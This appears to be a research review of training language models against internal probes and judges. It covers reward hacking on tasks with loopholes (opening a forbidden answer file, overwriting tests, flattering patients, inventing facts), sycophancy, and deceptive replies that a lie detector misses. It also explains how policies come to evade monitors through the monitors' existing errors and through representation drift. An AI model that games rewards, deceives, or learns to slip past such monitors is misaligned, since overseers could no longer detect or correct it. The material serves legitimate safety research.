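Reinforcement learning on the probes' scores did considerably better than ordinary fine-tuning to imitate the labelled interventions. With interventions inserted, the fine-tuned model achieved a total reduction of 39%, but its own answers did not become more accurate. This comparison is weak evidence because it relies on a single fine-tuning run.

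Other abilities changed little. On nine of ten standard benchmarks, the policy scored within about a point of the starting model, and on the tenth, MMLU, the score fell from 69.2 to 67.2. In a blind comparison of the two models' answers, Gemini preferred the trained policy's in 508 of 999 cases. A 10% reduction in false claims is apparently too small to affect such a comparison much.

### A forbidden answer file

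The second success is easier to verify because the misbehaviour leaves a record. Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on the arithmetic game Countdown. The model must combine numbers from a file to reach a target, but the prompt gives only a range that contains the target. A second file contains the target, and the prompt forbids the model to open it. Correct solutions earn a reward of 0.8 + 0.2/n, where n is the number of attempts, so a solution on the first attempt earns 1 and one on the second earns 0.9. Failures earn nothing, and opening the forbidden file carries no penalty.

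The penalty uses a linear score. Let M be the highest value of w·h over the tokens of one rollout (a complete attempt at the task, including the model's use of files). The policy makes 32 rollouts per problem, and each rollout's score is standardised within that group:

s = (M − mean of M in the group) / (standard deviation of M in the group).

The reward r then becomes

r′ = r − λ_g s, with λ_g = 0.4 · min(1, σ_g/σ_ref),

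where σ_g is the standard deviation of the task rewards in the group and σ_ref is its value at the start of training.

To estimate the strength of this penalty, suppose the probe gives one score to all rollouts that open the file and a lower one to all the others. If a share f of the group opens the file, the two standardised scores differ by 1/√(f(1 − f)). Before training, f was about 0.15, which gives a difference of 2.8 and an extra penalty of 1.12 at full strength. This exceeds the reward for a correct solution, so cheating would earn less than honest work even if every honest attempt failed. The penalty is weakest, at 0.8, when half of the group opens the file. Cheating then earns more on average than honest work if fewer than 20% of honest attempts succeed. Real scores overlap, so the actual penalty is less reliable.

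The factor λ_g removes the penalty when all rewards in a group are equal. This is useful once the policy solves everything honestly, because the probe's scores would then differ only by noise. But a policy that cheats successfully every time would also escape the penalty, so the method has to work early, while the group still contains some honest attempts.

Fel and colleagues trained for 150 updates with 512 rollouts each, and repeated every method with three random seeds. They then tested the trained models, without further training, on 512 chess puzzles in which a forbidden file contained the best move. Solving honestly means solving without opening the forbidden file:

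| | Countdown: opened the file | Countdown: solved honestly | Chess: opened the file | Chess: solved honestly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 100% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty, policy as reader | almost never | 96–98% | at most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| Penalty, frozen reader | almost never | 96–98% | at most 0.4% | 71% |

Under ordinary GRPO, cheating on Countdown rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Every version of the penalty suppressed the cheating in about the same time, whether or not gradients flowed through the probe, but the versions differed in how well the original probe worked afterwards. The penalty had no effect when a random direction replaced the probe's. Wu and Tang's similar experiment on programming lacked this control, so it gives weaker evidence that the direction itself matters.

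Another method, tested for comparison, removed every rollout that opened the file and then computed the advantages from the rest. It worked in only one of three runs, even though it used a perfect record of the cheating. A plausible reason is that removing these rollouts, unlike penalising them, doesn't push the policy away from cheating.

The outcome measure does not depend on the probe, since the environment records which files the model opens and whether its solution is correct. But "solved honestly" required little skill, because the target was always the lowest number in the range that the prompt gave. A policy could learn this and earn the full reward without opening the file. Fel and colleagues deliberately built this route into the task, so the penalty only had to steer the policy away from opening the file and towards another way of earning the full reward. In Wu and Tang's experiment,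 where the honest route was to solve hard programming problems, even the best penalty did not eliminate cheating.

### Why did examples from software tasks work?

Fel and colleagues used two kinds of direction, both from layer 19. They found one by logistic regression on Qwen's own rollouts in the Countdown environment, using the tokens where the model began a permitted or a forbidden action. This probe's success is unsurprising, because they fitted it on exactly the event they wanted to prevent. They could have identified the same event without a probe, from a log of opened files.

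The other direction was the difference of means between honest and cheating solutions that another author had written for general software tasks. None of the tasks involved Countdown. A probe fitted on constructed examples can easily fail on text that the policy writes itself, and Fel and colleagues don't explain why this one succeeded.

Several features of the set-up probably helped. Any uniform shift in the scores cancels within a group. Each rollout's score is its highest token score, so a single forbidden action is enough to raise it, however long the rollout is. Opening the file is also a large and distinct event, so a direction only loosely related to cheating could still rank rollouts where it happens above the rest. The same direction might miss subtler cheating, such as a program written to pass only the visible tests.

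The direction may also represent something general, such as breaking a rule to get a result. The random direction's failure is consistent with this but doesn't establish it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular concept, so we would expect it to fail either way. A stricter control would be a direction for something harmless that also occurs when the model cheats, such as opening a file. If that direction worked equally well, the software examples would not have needed to capture cheating in particular.

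The chess results don't settle this question, because they test the trained policy and not the probe. They do show that the policy learned more than to avoid one file name. Before training, Qwen opened the forbidden file in 30% of the chess puzzles and solved 26% of them honestly, which is 37% of those where it left the file alone. If training had only stopped it from opening the file, it would probably have solved about 37% honestly. It solved 48% to 71%, which suggests that it also became better at such puzzles, perhaps because it had practised working with files and submitting answers. This assumes that the puzzles on which it used to cheat were no easier than the others. The training task and the chess task are closely related, since both place the answer in a file and forbid the model to open it, so chess tests transfer to a new subject more than to a new form of cheating.

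The higher chess score with the frozen reader is hard to interpret because Fel and colleagues describe that reader inconsistently. In describing their method, they identify it as Qwen3.6-35B, a larger model with its own direction. In their results, they call it a frozen base model, which would normally mean a copy of the 9-billion-parameter starting model. They don't name the reader in the appendix on the experiment. The gain from at most 60% to 71% could therefore come from freezing the reader or from using a more capable one.

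The largest model that Fel and colleagues trained had 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Booth reports that Goodfire had tested the technique only on models roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Fel told Booth that larger models should represent concepts more cleanly. That would make probes more accurate, but a more capable policy may also find more ways to score well without behaving better, and these experiments cannot show which effect would be larger.

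### A behaviour that no single answer reveals

A probe's score can improve behaviour only if some answers show more of the behaviour than others. Fel and colleagues found that this condition failed in the DPO training of OLMo-3-7B. The model became more sycophantic during training, changing its answers more often after a user objected. Yet a language model judged fewer than 1% of the replies in the training pairs to be sycophantic, and more of these were rejected replies than preferred ones.

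The sycophancy probably comes from the difference between the models that wrote the replies. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the preferred replies, is more than ten times as sycophantic as the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. Learning to prefer the larger model's style apparently also makes a model more sycophantic, even when the replies contain no flattery.

The difference-of-means direction that worked best for steering sycophancy was a poor detector of it in the training data. Its highest-scoring tokens looked much like those of a random direction, and removing 30,000 high-scoring pairs reduced sycophancy only slightly. Adjusting the reward with the probe's score did no better than lowering the learning rate. Both reduced sycophancy only to the extent that the model learned less from the training overall.

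The same direction did work when the researchers used it in another way. DPO increases the margin by which the model prefers one reply to the other. Fel and colleagues penalised the degree to which this margin depended on the sycophancy direction, by adding λν² to the loss, with

ν = (∇m · v)(h · v).

Here m is the margin, v is the direction scaled to length 1, and h is the activation. The first factor measures how much the margin would change if the activation moved along v, and the second measures how far the activation already lies in that direction. The penalty therefore changes what the model can learn from a pair of replies even when neither is visibly sycophantic.

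With this penalty, sycophancy stayed close to its level before DPO, and the model kept nearly all of the gains on six benchmarks. Sycophancy was measured by how the model behaved after an objection, so the measure did not depend on the probe. The main run covered about 125,000 pairs in 975 updates. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

It is less clear whether rewards based on a probe's score generally fail against sycophancy. Fel and colleagues cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), among others, for the view that filtering data or adjusting the rewards of single examples has had little success. But Papadatos and Freedman claim in their title that linear probe penalties reduce sycophancy. Both claims could be true if the penalty works when the model's answers differ in how much they flatter the user, as they would when a user has just objected, and fails on pairs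 like those used for OLMo.

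## When has a policy exploited a probe, and what reduced it?

A penalty on a probe's score stopped Qwen3.5-9B from opening a forbidden file, but a similar penalty failed in most of Wong and colleagues' runs on programming problems. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on three tasks that each had a loophole, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. They also used their training runs, about 670 in all, to test which changes made a probe harder to exploit.

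Their probes are attention-based, with a small neural network before the attention step. They read the current policy's activations, and no gradient flows through the score. The researchers first tried linear probes, fitted by logistic regression on averaged or last-token activations, but these were very sensitive to answer length, and the policy easily evaded them as its answers grew longer during training. Linear probes would therefore probably have done worse in the same experiments.

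### Three tasks with a loophole

In the programming task, as in Wu and Tang's, the policy can exploit a loophole by overwriting the test function. The rewards are also the same, at 0.5 for compiling and 3 for passing the tests.

In the medical task, the policy answers a patient who suggests a diagnosis that is wrong half of the time. The reward is 1 if the answer agrees with a physician's and 0.5 if it is wrong but agrees with the patient, so the policy can get partial reward by flattering the patient. In the biography task, the reward combines accuracy, number of facts and writing quality. The number of facts counts double, and the policy can raise it by inventing facts.

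In the simplest intervention, every answer that the probe scores above a threshold receives a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution. The programming probe was fitted on examples of deception and sycophancy unrelated to programming. Most runs with this penalty still ended in cheating, and the trained policy solved slightly fewer problems than the starting model. Most runs also ended in cheating when the penalty came from a judge, a 235-billion-parameter model that reads only the answer's text.

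### Bad texts first, shifted activations later

A cheating answer can get a low score for two reasons. The probe may have scored that kind of text too low even before the policy was trained. Or the policy's activations may have changed during training (representation drift), so that the same text now scores lower than it would have at the start. To tell the two apart, Wong and colleagues ran the starting model and the trained policy on the same answers and compared the probe's scores.

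With a threshold of 0.48, a cheating program that scores 0.8 is penalised. (The threshold is the one actually used, but the scores are invented.) If the policy switches to a different cheating program that scores 0.4 on the starting model's activations, it has exploited an error the probe already had. If that second program scores 0.15 on the policy's own activations, the drift is −0.25. The drift lowers the score further, but 0.4 was already low enough to avoid the penalty.

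In these runs, the policy first learned to cheat in ways that the probe misjudged, and representation drift appeared only once cheating was the dominant behaviour. Someone who checked only at the end of training would see both and could wrongly conclude that drift had caused the probe to miss the cheating. The average drift was −0.24, concentrated at layer 22, where the probe was, and at nearby layer 18. The probe at layer 9 showed no drift.

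### When does cheating pay?

The rewards explain why the monitor's existing errors were enough. Let r be the share of cheating answers that the monitor flags, f the share of honest answers that it flags, and p the share of honest attempts that pass the tests. On average, a successful cheat earns 3.5 − 3r and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3p − 3f.

Wong and colleagues work this out for a monitor with 90% accuracy at a time when 35% of honest attempts pass. Cheating earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8, and trying earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25, so honest work pays better. (The figure of 1.25 assumes that the monitor wrongly flags 10% of all honest attempts. If it flagged only 10% of the correct ones, as the paper's wording suggests, trying would earn about 1.45.)

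Comparing the two formulas, honest work pays better whenever

r − f > 1 − p,

which at p = 0.35 means a gap of more than 0.65 between the two flagging rates. On a test set of programs from this task, the simple probe flagged 51% of cheating answers and 9.6% of the others, a gap of only 0.41. At those rates, cheating earns 1.97 and trying 1.26. So cheating paid better from the outset, even though the probe had an accuracy of 76% and an AUROC of 0.84.

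Two monitors with the same accuracy can perform very differently in training. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. At 70% or 90% accuracy, these simulated monitors did at least as well as real probes and judges that were equally or more accurate before training. The policy can't learn to exploit random errors, because every kind of cheating is equally likely to be caught. Suppose instead that a probe always flags nine of ten equally common kinds of cheating and never flags the tenth. It also catches 90% of cheating answers, but the tenth kind always earns the full reward of 3.5, so training soon makes it the most common kind.

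At 70% accuracy, cheating earns an average reward of 1.4 and trying earns only 0.65, so average rewards alone can't explain why even that simulated monitor performed about as well as the real ones. The policy also has to discover a cheat and repeat it often enough to benefit from the higher average, and random penalties may slow that process.

Judges' accuracy before training also poorly predicted how well they would hold up during it. Four judges performed similarly on a fixed test set, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy once the policy trained against them. The trained policy solved 19.4% of problems with GLM 5.1 as the judge, compared with 12.7% with the original judge. Adding a second judge offers limited protection, because training against one judge can also reduce the accuracy of others. In three runs against the original judge, its accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy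 of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%.

### Fitting the probe on the cheating itself

The most direct remedy is to fit the probe on real examples of the cheating it has to detect. Wong and colleagues fitted a new probe of the same attention-based type on answers from three runs that had no monitor and ended in cheating. On held-out programs, it had an AUROC of 0.983 and flagged 92% of cheating answers. Its published accuracy and precision imply that it also flagged about 6% of non-cheating answers, a gap of about 86 percentage points between the two rates.

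As a penalty, this probe suppressed cheating when the researchers repeated the three runs with the same seeds, and also in seven runs with new seeds. The seed mainly determines the order of the training problems. The average drift was 0.00 with the old seeds but −0.32 with the new ones, which is at least as large as with the simple probe. A developer who sees no cheating in such a run could easily miss that the probe has become less reliable.

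This almost drift-free result has little practical use because it depends on repeating the same runs, and few developers can afford to train a large model twice. The comparison may also favour the new probe. According to the paper's appendix, these runs used medium-difficulty problems, some of which also appeared in the data used to fit the probe.

An earlier, smaller version of the experiment gives some evidence about linear probes. It used a logistic regression fitted on cheating programs from the same environment, and none of the three runs with a penalty ended in cheating. That version stopped after 200 updates instead of 400, so it would have missed any later failure.

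### Discarding instead of penalising

Dropping flagged answers from the update (screening) eliminated representation drift when the monitor was a probe, presumably because the probe's score doesn't affect the rewards of the remaining answers. Two unflagged answers that do equally well on the task get the same reward even if their probe scores are 0.1 and 0.4, whereas a penalty proportional to the score would favour the answer with 0.1.

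Screening did not eliminate cheating, however. Cheating answers that the probe misses keep their full reward, so the policy can still learn from them. Screening brought no benefit with judges.

When Wong and colleagues used perfect labels to discard every answer that cheated successfully, four of ten runs still ended in cheating. They counted a program as cheating only if it overwrote the tests and would otherwise have failed, so correct programs that overwrote the tests stayed in the batch and received a reward of 3.5. Training therefore reinforced overwriting the tests, which later earned reward for incorrect programs too. Discarding answers also mostly failed for Fel and colleagues on Countdown. A filter that discards answers should remove closely related behaviour as well as the forbidden behaviour itself, even if this produces many false positives.

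### How strong should the penalty be?

If training multiplies the penalty by k, honest work earns more reward than cheating when k(r − f) > 1 − p. For the simple probe, the left side is 0.41 at the standard strength, 0.21 at half strength and 0.83 at double strength. Since 1 − p is 0.65, only the doubled penalty meets the condition. This broadly matches the experiments, in which stronger penalties and lower thresholds reduced cheating. Weak penalties had no effect on cheating, and the policy kept incurring them instead of learning to avoid them.

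But stronger penalties also increased representation drift. For each run, Wong and colleagues calculated the ratio of the penalty's average size to that of the rest of the reward over the first 20 updates. Runs with a higher ratio were less likely to end in cheating (a correlation of −0.65), and their probe scores tended to drift further downwards, though this correlation was much weaker (−0.24).

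When the penalty was proportional to the score and set to double strength, 40% of runs degenerated, meaning the policy stopped producing useful programs. False positives explain how this can happen. The penalty at this setting is 6 times the score, so if honest programs score 0.4 on average and 35% of them pass, the average reward for trying is 0.5 + 1.05 − 2.4 = −0.85. In one degenerate run, a trivial program that made no attempt at the problem scored 0.03, which would give it a reward of about 0.32, higher than the average for trying. Drift was also extreme in the runs that collapsed under a probe, averaging −0.62.

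False positives alone can create enough pressure to weaken a probe, even in a run that looks healthy. In one run with a low threshold, the probe at first flagged about 60% of answers, although none cheated. The policy never learned to cheat, but its activations drifted until the probe flagged almost nothing. The probe became more accurate on that run's own answers, since all its flags had been mistakes, but by then it caught only 48% of a separate set of cheating programs, down from 89%.

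### Easier problems

Wong and colleagues also reduced cheating by training on easier problems, without changing the monitor. They made three training sets of equal size, on which the starting model solved 20%, 38% and 49% of problems. Without a monitor, all runs on the hardest set ended in cheating, compared with 60% on the easiest. Cheating also took hold about 70 updates later on the easiest set. Doubling the length of these runs barely changed the result, so the easier problems did more than delay cheating.

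When 20% of honest attempts pass, a monitor must flag cheating at a rate more than 0.80 higher than it flags honest attempts for honesty to earn more reward. The required gap falls to 0.51 when 49% pass. This threshold can't explain the results of runs without a monitor, where a successful cheat always earns more than the average honest attempt. GRPO compares attempts within a group, which may explain those results.

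Suppose one of 16 programs cheats successfully and three others pass honestly. The four that pass earn 3.5 and the other twelve earn 0.5, so the cheat's advantage is 1.73. If seven others pass honestly, the cheat's advantage falls to 1.0, and the update also reinforces seven honest solutions instead of three. Training therefore reinforces the first few cheats less on easier problems. Wu and Tang found that one of their models never returned to cheating on easier problems, which fits this account.

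### Medical advice and biographies

For the other two tasks, Wong and colleagues combined these changes. They lowered the monitor's threshold and replaced hard problems with easier ones. They used the probe to discard answers, and they switched to a more capable judge model, which they used to penalise answers.

In the medical task, the simple probe did not reduce cheating. The improved probe reduced it by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level of a policy trained without the loophole, and accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. The improved judge reduced cheating by 23.2 points.

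The medical probe was weak. Its AUROC on answers from this task was 0.65, and at the lower threshold it flagged 75% of cheating answers and 48% of the others. It still worked, perhaps largely because of how the task rewards answers. Agreeing with a mistaken patient gets only half the reward of a correct answer, whereas in programming a cheat gets as much reward as an honest solution. A weak filter may be enough when a policy that knows the correct answer already gets more reward for giving it.

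The biography probe had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.68, but the improved version reduced cheating by only 9 points, compared with 86.2 for the improved judge. The average scores of the biographies show the same difference:

| | Number of facts (maximum 1) | Share of facts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Trained without the loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Loophole, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 |
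| Loophole, improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| Loophole, improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The probe caught 68% of cheating biographies in the test set but only about 30% of those that emerged in training. It had been fitted on an existing collection of labelled hallucinations. Prasad and colleagues, whose probes did help to reduce false claims, fitted theirs on the same model's answers to the same kind of question, and scored single claims instead of whole answers. The judge may also have had an advantage because it is a much larger model and could identify false claims that Qwen3-4B lacks the knowledge to identify.

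### A near-perfect probe as the whole reward

In all these experiments, most of the reward still came from the task. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford student project, tested using a probe as the only source of reward, with Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown. After the model's ordinary training on correct answers, a linear probe could predict from the activation at the end of its reasoning whether a solution would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.98.

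The probe was very useful for selection. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. The students then continued training with the probe's estimated probability of correctness as the only reward. The probe read a copy of the policy that they refreshed each round, and the score was detached:

| Update | Average probe score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 57% |
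| 20 | 0.56 | 58% |
| 40 | 0.69 | 53% |
| 60 | 0.95 | 39% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 32% |

Accuracy rose only slightly, then fell by 25 points. A second run started from a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning, and it did worse. Its accuracy fell from 30% to 17%, while the probe score again reached 0.99.

The probe had learned to detect a style of reasoning that usually accompanied correct answers. In the model's ordinary answers, stock phrases of careful reasoning had a correlation of 0.32 with correctness. By the end of the second run, every answer contained several of these phrases, and the correlation had fallen to 0.03. Selecting among 16 of the model's ordinary answers didn't cause this problem, because the phrases still correlated with correctness there.

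### Why a baseline is safe

Yeung and Ramaswamy argue that the same probe could safely serve as a baseline, which training subtracts from the reward to get the advantage. The reward comes from an exact check of the arithmetic, and the baseline for each answer would be the average probe score of the other answers in its group.

This is safe because the baseline b doesn't depend on answer i. Its average effect on the update is

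b Σ π(y|x) ∇ log π(y|x) = b ∇ Σ π(y|x) = b ∇ 1 = 0,

since the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 whatever the policy's weights are. For example, if the other answers have an average probe score of 0.6, a correct answer gets an advantage of 0.4 and a wrong one −0.6. If the policy drives the probe's scores up to 1, the advantages become 0 and −1. A correct answer still beats a wrong one by exactly 1, so a higher probe score brings the policy nothing.

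A poor baseline makes the updates noisier, and the proof covers only the average update. Yeung and Ramaswamy wrote the code for this method but never ran the comparison, so the proof is the only evidence that it is safe. A baseline also needs a trustworthy reward alongside it, so it can't replace a missing one.

The students tested two compromises, both of which still need the exact check. The first multiplied the exact check by the probe's score, which limited a wrong answer's reward to 0.1. The second used the probe to choose which half of the sampled answers to learn from. Accuracy on the first answer given was 61.1% with the first method and 59.8% with the second, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training. The gains were not statistically significant when the students counted only one answer per problem, but neither method caused a collapse.

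The collapse is convincing for this model, because the exact check measured accuracy independently and the fall was large in both runs. It is unclear how far the result generalises, because this is an unreviewed course project with one tiny model, one task and one run from each starting point. The students also fitted the probe without controlling for style, so a probe fitted on better contrastive data might have stayed reliable for longer.

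### Training with a lie detector

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) placed a linear probe one step further from the policy. They used 65,000 prompts, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. They trained the probe, a logistic regression on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 5% of the prompts and used it to help label the rest. A truthful reply scored 1, a lie the probe caught scored −1, and a lie it missed scored 2, which imitates human raters who prefer a pleasing lie unless something alerts them to it.

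In the simulated preferences, a lie that the probe misses is preferred to the truth 73% of the time. For a lie that the probe catches, the paper's formula gives about 12%, although its text says 5%. The researchers trained a reward model on these preferences, then used GRPO to train the policy against the reward model, so the policy was never optimised directly against the probe. The labels came from the original model's activations, so representation drift could not have affected them.

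How often the trained policy deceived depended on how many lies the probe caught. With a probe that caught 95% of lies, 8% of the policy's replies were deceptive. With one that caught 57%, the share was 93%. The shift from low to high deception came at a detection rate of roughly 70% to 75%.

That is much higher than it would be if the probe missed lies at random. With random misses, lies would win most comparisons only if the probe caught fewer than about 38% of them. The policy had evidently learned which lies the probe would miss, even though its only information about the probe came through the reward model.

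A stronger KL penalty reduced lying when the probe's detection rate was only about 70%. With penalty weights below 0.05, about 90% of replies were lies that escaped detection, but the share of lies fell towards zero as the weight increased. The penalty made much less difference when the detection rate was about 90%. Cundy and Gleave normally used a weight of 0.1. Wong and colleagues used 0.001, as did Yeung and Ramaswamy. This lower weight may have contributed to their failures, although the same weight can have different effects with different rewards.

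DPO was safer than GRPO. It kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates, probably because it learns from a fixed set of replies and so never discovers new ones that escape the probe. GRPO generally produced more deception when the reward model was more powerful. However, methods that let the policy explore, as GRPO does, usually produce more capable models. These results come from a single dataset and a model that its developers had already trained to be honest.

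### Would a simple check of the output do?

A probe may be unnecessary when a behaviour leaves clear evidence in the text. An informal experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic with a reward that also accepted a particular wrong answer that appeared in the prompt. Within about five updates, the model stopped calculating and copied that answer. A linear probe separated copied answers from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.998. But comparing the answer with the number in the prompt identified every case, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98.

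The experimenter then accepted only answers with written steps, hoping to produce a cheat that was harder to spot. None became established, and the model learned to calculate instead. The experiment used only one tiny model and one seed, so it doesn't show that hidden cheating is rare.

The same objection applies to stronger studies, including the Countdown experiment by Fel and colleagues. In the programming task, a search for the name of the test function would find most cheating. Researchers choose such tasks because they need a reliable record of cheating to judge the probe. In practice, a probe is most useful for behaviour that no simple check can detect, such as a lie about information only the model has. In those cases, a developer would also find it hardest to notice that the policy had begun to exploit the probe.

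## Does it matter whose activations are read, and whether gradients pass through the probe?

Training against a probe can change the policy's answers or only the activations behind them. How much it changes the answers depends on which model's activations the probe reads and on whether gradients pass through the probe's score (attached) or not (detached).

### The two parts of the gradient

Let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives answer y, and let s(y) be the probe's score for that answer, computed from the policy's own activations. The average penalty is

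J = Σ π(y) s(y),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Both π and s depend on the policy's weights, so the product rule gives two terms. Since ∇π = π ∇ log π, they are

∇J = E[s(y) ∇ log π(y)] + E[∇s(y)].

Training moves the weights against this gradient, so the sampling term, E[s ∇ log π], makes high-scoring answers less probable. The activation term, E[∇s], lowers the score of a given answer without directly making it less probable. Fel and colleagues derive the same two terms for a penalty that sums token scores.

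| | Sampling term | Activation term |
|---|---|---|
| Attached score, current policy as reader | present | present |
| Detached score, current policy as reader | present | removed |
| Frozen reader | present | zero |

When the probe reads a frozen model's activations, the activation term is zero because the policy's weights don't affect those activations for a given text. When the probe reads the current policy's activations and its score is detached, the weights do affect the activations, but the update ignores this effect. The two setups therefore differ only over several updates, as the policy's activations change.

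A small example shows how differently the two terms can act. Suppose a policy cheats in 90% of its answers, and the probe scores cheating answers 1 and honest ones 0. The policy has one parameter, a, that sets the log-odds of cheating, and another, c, that sets the score of a cheating answer. The average penalty is pc, where p = σ(a) is the probability of cheating. At the start, the sampling term lowers a at a rate of p(1 − p)c = 0.09, while the activation term lowers c at a rate of p = 0.9.

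With an attached score, c reaches zero when the cheating rate has only fallen from 90% to about 89.5%. With a detached score, c stays at 1 and the cheating rate falls to 10%, but this takes about 24 times as many steps. In a real network, the ratio depends on how easily the weights can change each quantity.

In practice, backpropagating through the probe's score may give only the activation term of the gradient, because backpropagation can't pass through the random choice of a token. The sampling term is missing unless the developer adds a policy-gradient update.

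### Fixed probes and frozen readers

Some papers use "frozen" to describe the probe, and others use it to describe the reader model, whose activations the probe scores. A frozen probe keeps the same weights w and bias b throughout training. If the reader is the current policy, the activation h for a given text changes with every update, so the text's score, w·h + b, can change too. If the reader is also frozen, h is constant and the text always gets the same score.

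*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026) reports that "frozen" probes fail, meaning fixed probes on a model that is still changing. This is compatible with Fel and colleagues' report that a "frozen base" works well, because in their setup both the probe and the model are fixed.

### Training through the probe

Libon and colleagues started with two models that comply with harmful requests: Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has no moderation mechanism, and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from which an automated tool had removed the tendency to refuse. They fitted a linear probe on layer-19 activations from 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers in BeaverTails, a public dataset.

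They then trained each model for up to 50 updates. At each update, the model answered eight harmful and eight harmless requests, and training lowered the average over all answer tokens of

max(0, 1 + s(h)).

This is a hinge loss, so a token contributes no gradient once its score reaches −1. A KL penalty kept the model's answers to ordinary instructions close to those of the starting model.

In Fel and colleagues' method, the policy generated the text and gradients passed through the probe. They describe the method as keeping both terms of the gradient. But the published loss only averages the scores of answers the model has already sampled, so it appears to contain only the activation term. If so, behaviour can change only indirectly, because later layers use the altered activations to choose the next token.

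Libon and colleagues compared keeping the probe fixed, updating it from its current weights after every model update, and refitting it from scratch each time. They also tried a set of 16 non-linear probes, which flags a token if any one of them does. The table shows the average harmfulness of answers to 40 requests they didn't use to choose the checkpoint. StrongREJECT, an automated grader, rated how useful each answer would be for doing harm, from 0 to 1.

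| | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Linear probe, fixed | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Linear probe, updated | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Linear probe, refitted from scratch | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 16 non-linear probes, fixed | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 16 non-linear probes, updated | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 16 non-linear probes, refitted from scratch | 0.05 | 0.22 |

With fixed probes, the loss fell to zero but the models still gave harmful answers. Updating the probes changed the behaviour much more than whether they were linear. The individual figures are rough, as a second evaluation of the same Llama checkpoints on the same requests gave 0.58 for the fixed linear probe and 0.35 for the updated one, a much smaller gap than in the table.

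The fixed probe failed because the average scores of harmful and harmless texts fell together until both were on the harmless side of the boundary. The two groups were still separable. Subtracting the same multiple of w from every activation would have this effect, because replacing h with h − cw lowers every score by c‖w‖².

Updating the probe moves its boundary back between the harmful and harmless examples, so a shift that affects all texts equally no longer lowers the loss. To lower it, the activations of the model's own answers have to become more like those of the harmless examples and less like those of the harmful ones. The updated probes also rotated by up to about 90° during training, so the boundary's orientation changed as well as its position.

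Each update of the probe used the same 1,500 labelled answers, reprocessed by the current model. The updates therefore corrected for changes in the activations but didn't train the probe on new kinds of harmful text.

### What the models did instead

The loss specifies which activations to avoid, but not what a good answer is. At the selected checkpoints with updated probes, at most 1% of answers were explicit refusals. The models often reinterpreted the request instead. For example, when asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the trained Llama said that a "bomb" is an especially tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.

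Other answers looked like compliance but contained nothing usable, and a large share, particularly from Mistral, was broken or repetitive text. StrongREJECT gives all of these low scores because they don't help anyone do harm. The low scores are therefore evidence that the models behaved less harmfully, but not that they behaved as a developer would want. The problem was mostly confined to harmful requests, and the models still answered at least 94% of a set of harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones.

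The change was also easy to undo by accident. After fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations, the harmfulness of the Llama model trained with 16 updated non-linear probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The original Llama, with its ordinary safety training, stayed at about 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. Libon and colleagues suggest that the new training may have overridden a small update, but they didn't test this.

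### Attached scores for honesty

The honesty experiment produced more sensible answers. Libon and colleagues fitted probes on layers 20 to 35 of Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, using examples of instructed lying. They then trained the model against these probes and measured its honesty on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked plainly.

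Before training, 47% of the answers were honest. Training raised the share to 63% with one updated linear probe per layer, 75% with several linear probes per layer, and 70% with 16 non-linear ones. The model's general abilities hardly changed. When asked to write an article proving that Tyrannosaurus rex never existed, the trained model replied that the dinosaur did exist and cited the fossil evidence. The answers stayed coherent and relevant, unlike many in the harmlessness experiment.

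The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the same 100 prompts to choose a checkpoint and to score it. They evaluated up to 30 checkpoints per run and reported the most honest one that kept at least 95% of the starting model's general performance. With 100 prompts, each percentage has a standard error of about 4 to 5 points, so the differences between the kinds of probe are also uncertain. The published honesty results cover only updated probes, so they don't show whether a fixed probe would have failed here too.

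### A detached reward for harmlessness

Fel and colleagues repeated the harmlessness experiment with the same two models, data and KL penalty, but they used the probe's score only as a reward, and there was no other reward. Their probe was a difference of means between harmful and safe answers, again at layer 19.

They gave each token a penalty of

G_t = s_t + γ s_{t+1} + γ² s_{t+2} + …,

where s_t is the score of token t and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. This penalises a token for the harmful text that follows it but not for the text before it. The researchers then applied the basic policy gradient to these penalties. In one version, the reader was the current policy and they refitted the direction after every update. In the other, both the direction and the reader were fixed.

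With the frozen reader, harmfulness on 100 test requests fell from about 0.70 to 0.01 in both models. The attached method of Libon and colleagues, with its updated probe, reached 0.16 on Mistral and 0.19 on Llama in the same comparison. The next table uses only prompts that played no part in choosing the checkpoints:

| | Mistral: harmfulness | Mistral: safe requests answered | Llama: harmfulness | Llama: safe requests answered |
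|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.73 | 91% | 0.72 | 89% |
| Attached, updated probe | 0.21 | 91% | 0.30 | 86% |
| Detached, current policy as reader | 0.01 | 72% | 0.02 | 73% |
| Detached, frozen reader | 0.01 | 67% | 0.03 | 81% |

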